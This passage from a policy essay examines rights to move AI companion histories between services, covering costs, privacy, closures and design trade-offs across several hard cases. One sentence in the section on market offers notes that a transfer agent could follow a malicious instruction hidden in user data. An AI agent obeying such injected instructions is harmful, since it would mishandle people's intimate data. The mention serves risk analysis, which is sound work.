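An export may also prolong the distress it is supposed to relieve. Poonsiriwong and colleagues link repeated repair attempts to a belief that the change can be reversed, and a portability right might make every loss look reversible.

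More modest promises would help. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), which covers companions with bodies, suggests letting users choose what matters most to them, such as the voice or the shared memories, so that companies commit only to what they can deliver. Yuan and colleagues want exports to list what is missing, and importing services to explain what they have changed or can't reproduce. Ana might get a receipt showing that the new service had stored all 40,000 messages, could read about 3,900 at once, and had not copied Milo's voice.

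A saved archive also gives users time. After the RedNote user said they had no computer, someone suggested saving the records first and rebuilding later. Ana could do the same, and in two years a better model might do more with Milo's old replies. A move therefore reliably preserves the record and sometimes a likeness the user accepts, but it can't guarantee the relationship.

### Costs to small providers and other people

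Riley acknowledges that portability has implementation costs but predicts that the benefits will "dwarf" them, without giving figures for either. The computing cost of an import may be low for a small provider. Suppose a new service has to read Ana's 2 million tokens once to write its own notes. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, this would cost $2, or a fifth of a $10 monthly subscription.

Engineering, security and customer support would cost much more. Shared infrastructure can reduce some of these costs. According to the Data Transfer Initiative (2026), small companies can now connect to servers running its transfer software instead of running their own. A law could also exempt small companies, as several existing laws do, but a blanket exemption would leave out many of the apps most likely to close. A better law would require every provider to offer a download and impose the costlier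 duties only on large ones.

Other people's privacy is harder to protect. When Ana moves Milo, a second company gets the details of Iva's surgery. Slachmuijlder, writing in Tech and Social Cohesion, warns that "a portable profile is also a portable dossier". Zweifel-Keegan (2024), in *Portable Trust*, supports portability as a way to give people control over their data, but says it also creates privacy, security and integrity risks and needs consistent safeguards.

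One such risk is that someone who gets into Ana's account could request everything she has ever told Milo. A waiting period with an alert to her phone would give her a chance to stop the request. But if the service is closing on Friday, a week's wait would be too long, so the law would have to allow a faster route with stronger identity checks.

Control of intimate data is also one of the main grounds for portability. It supports a right to delete as much as a right to move, and Riley's essay treats both as essential. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) describes a user who had cleared and archived a chat but still got notifications most days as the bot tried to start another conversation. If Ana can delete the old copy once she is satisfied with the move, only one company will hold Iva's details again.

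The new provider may want the data for its own purposes. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) tells its advertising-industry readers that the import feature will substantially affect advertisers. A right to move a companion would protect users better if the new provider could use the imported history only to run the companion, unless the user separately agreed to other uses.

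Portability may also leave future users worse off. *Beyond Provenance* (2026) presents an economic model of the memories that AI services build up about people. Any number of services can use the same memory at once, but it goes out of date unless the person and the platform keep refreshing it. In the model, portability gives more services access to memories now but reduces the total stock of memories in the long run.

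Portability could discourage companies from building good memory features. Suppose such a feature costs a company $40 per user and makes each user stay six months longer, which brings in $60. If portability halves that extra time, the feature brings in only $30 and the company has no reason to build it. Companion users may partly make up for this, because many write and correct their companion's notes themselves and might do more if they could keep the result. In the model, sole ownership of the memories by either the platform or the user does worse than arrangements that divide the rights between them.

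### If the companion has interests of its own

If companions can have interests, their interests count too. Knox and colleagues quote Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which a group of about twenty people needs to move software creatures called digients to a new platform but can't afford it. A company offers to pay in exchange for non-exclusive rights to the digients. The deal would keep the digients' world from emptying, but it would also give the company copies of them to use as it liked.

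The same conflict could arise with Milo. An interest in continuing would favour moving him before a shutdown, but would count against a move that left a second Milo behind to be deleted, or sent him to a provider that treated him worse. If Beckmann and Butlin are right that a new model brings a new mind, storing the old weights would do more for him than exporting his files. Asking him wouldn't settle this, because models' statements about themselves are poor evidence.

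### Market offers and careful closures

Google, Meta and Anthropic already offer import tools, though no law requires them to. In *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (2025), Riley, a leading advocate of portability, argues that widespread voluntary tools could make "further complicated and burdensome regulation" unnecessary, but that regulators should and will step in if companies begin to lock data up.

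AI agents may also make moving easier. The Data Transfer Initiative suggests that an agent connected to two services could copy a user's data from one to the other. The agent would connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models work with outside software. But an agent might mishandle the data or follow a malicious instruction hidden in it, and the old provider could close the connection.

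So far, the law seems to have changed what companies do much more where it imposes a clear duty than where the duty is heavily qualified. DTI credits the GDPR with helping to create a universal expectation that people can download their data. Direct transfer between providers, which the GDPR requires only where technically feasible, remains rare, though DTI's author finds it hard to imagine that feasibility is still a plausible barrier.

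Companies also have more reason to support imports than exports. Imports bring in customers, so companies have a reason to build them even without a law, whereas exports help customers leave. A company that is about to close has little to gain from either.

The alternative is a duty to close services with care. Yuan and colleagues show that a general duty can leave much open. China's final rules, unlike the draft, cover copying data as well as notice of termination, but they don't prescribe a single way to withdraw a companion. Tencent's Yuanbao stopped displaying conversations once its agent feature closed on 30 June. Alibaba's Qwen told users to save their conversations before the shutdown. Doubao let users view and save their histories for another three months, but one user reported that it had no option to export conversations. In its notice, Doubao also recommended Maoxiang for creating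 new characters but didn't guarantee that existing ones would transfer.

A more precise duty could specify the notice period and the contents of the export. But it wouldn't help someone who wants to leave a service that isn't closing, and it would help GPT-4o's users only if it covered changes of model. Portability doesn't help people who would rather have a good ending than a move. The fifth premise is therefore too strong. A right adds something that markets and careful closures don't provide, but it doesn't replace them.

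### Who proposes what

DTI published five principles for AI in August 2025. Under these principles, users should be able to download their personal data and have it sent directly to another service. The data should include personal data used to customise the service, but not model weights or training data. Services should use an open specification that works in both directions, communicate through open protocols without unduly restrictive terms, and vet each other's security before a direct transfer.

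Riley's essay, which introduced the principles, defines personal data to include the AI's replies. That would settle the main GDPR dispute over Milo's files. The principles are less clear about inferences. In 2024 DTI excluded inferred data, along with data that a service derives internally and doesn't share with the user. The 2025 definition doesn't mention inferences. Suppose ChatGPT has noted that Ana avoids conflict with her mother. OpenAI would have had good grounds to withhold that note under the 2024 position, but Ana could fairly claim it under the 2025 principles because it helps to customise the service.

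DTI also saw a possible loophole in 2024. If the duty covered only unprocessed data, a company could process everything on arrival, discard the original and have nothing left that it was required to hand over. A companion app might keep its own summaries of Ana's life and delete the conversations they came from.

Kevin Bankston of the digital rights group CDT puts more emphasis on the receiving company. The Data Transfer Initiative cites Bankston's June 2026 essay, *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable*, for the point that companies could do more, especially on imports. The title suggests that users should get an imperfect transfer now rather than wait for a complete standard.

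*Data Portability Revisited*, by Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, argues that the usual idea of portability is too narrow. European law lets people move data from one company to another, but a company still holds the data before and after the move. The article proposes that individuals gather their data in a secure space they control. Milo's description, transcript and notes would then be kept in Ana's own store, and each new service would ask her for access. If a provider closed, she would already have the files. But she would have to protect the store and pay for it, and a provider might still withhold its own inferences. Paulius Jurcys, one of the article's four authors, co-founded Prifina, a company that works on user-held data.

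*The Memory Wars* (2025) goes further than DTI by calling for regulations that guarantee "complete portability" of AI memory. It also says companies should disclose what their systems remember about a user, how they use it and how they have edited it.

Some economists would replace portability with an "in-situ" right, which brings the algorithms to the data. Van Alstyne, Parker and colleagues propose this in *Better AI Data Rights*, where they describe portability as only a partial step. Ana's history would stay with OpenAI, and a rival's software would work on it there. This would avoid a second full copy of Iva's medical details, but Ana would still depend on the company she wanted to leave, and the right would be worthless once that company deleted the data. The idea works better with the store that Fenwick and colleagues propose, because the rival's software could then work on the data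 in Ana's own store.

### Five designs and four hard cases

These proposals suggest five possible laws. Three would give users a download, a direct transfer or an import at the new provider. A fourth would require a company closing its service to publish its software or leave a copy in escrow for a successor. The last would give users notice and temporary access to the old version, but no file.

Four cases show where each design needs exceptions. In the first, a provider has just excluded Leo, who is 16, because he is a minor. In the second, a company withdrew an invented persona called Coach because it urged users to eat too little. In the third, a small app with 5,000 subscribers has run out of money. In the fourth, the companion is a princess who belongs to a film studio.

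| Design | Leo | Coach | Bankrupt app | Studio's princess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download only | He keeps his history but could use it on a lax service | Users keep their chats, and the company keeps its prompt | Works if users get the file before the servers stop | Users keep the conversations as a record |
| Direct transfer | The old provider can send his age status and check the recipient | The old provider can mark the withdrawn parts | Fails once nobody runs the connection | The history can move, but a licence doesn't move with it |
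| Duty to import | Needs an exception for services that exclude minors | Needs a right to refuse harmful material | Helps anyone who already has a file | Needs an exception for infringing characters |
| Release or escrow on closure | Published software has no age check, but a successor could add one | Must leave Coach out | Suits this case best, but can't include a rented model | Must leave the princess out unless the studio agrees |
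| Notice and temporary access | Could prolong the chats that the age rule was meant to end | Needs an exception for urgent withdrawals | Needs money set aside in advance | Lasts only as long as the studio's permission |

Leo's case shows why temporary access should distinguish between reading and talking. He could have three months to read and save his old conversations without getting new replies. Direct transfer might even help protect him. The Data Transfer Initiative describes Helmit, a German app that imports children's social media data and scans it on the family's own device. It alerts parents to signs of grooming or severe bullying without letting them read everything. A similar tool could check a teenager's companion chats, though parents and teenagers may disagree about whether it should.

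**Coach.** A company that withdraws a dangerous persona shouldn't have to keep it running or help a competitor run it. But if providers could refuse any transfer just by calling it unsafe, they could avoid the obligation entirely. The law could require the old provider to say which component it had withdrawn and why, and let users challenge the decision. Users would still get their own chats, which might help a doctor or a court understand what Coach had told the user.

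**The bankrupt app.** Every design that depends on the company's help is weakest when the company has no money or staff. Automatic backups would reduce the damage. If the app sent each user a copy every month, someone who wrote as much as Ana would lose at most a month of conversation, or about 1,100 of 40,000 messages. The company could also save for a gradual closure. If three months of servers and model rental cost $30,000, it could save that amount in a year by setting aside 50 cents a month from each of its 5,000 subscribers. The law would have to protect this fund from the company's other creditors.

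If the duty to import had no exceptions, the new provider could be fined for refusing to import the princess and sued for importing her. The provider could instead import what the user had said and the events they remembered together, and offer a companion with a different name, face and backstory. Some users would accept that, but others would want the princess herself, and only a licence from the studio would help them.
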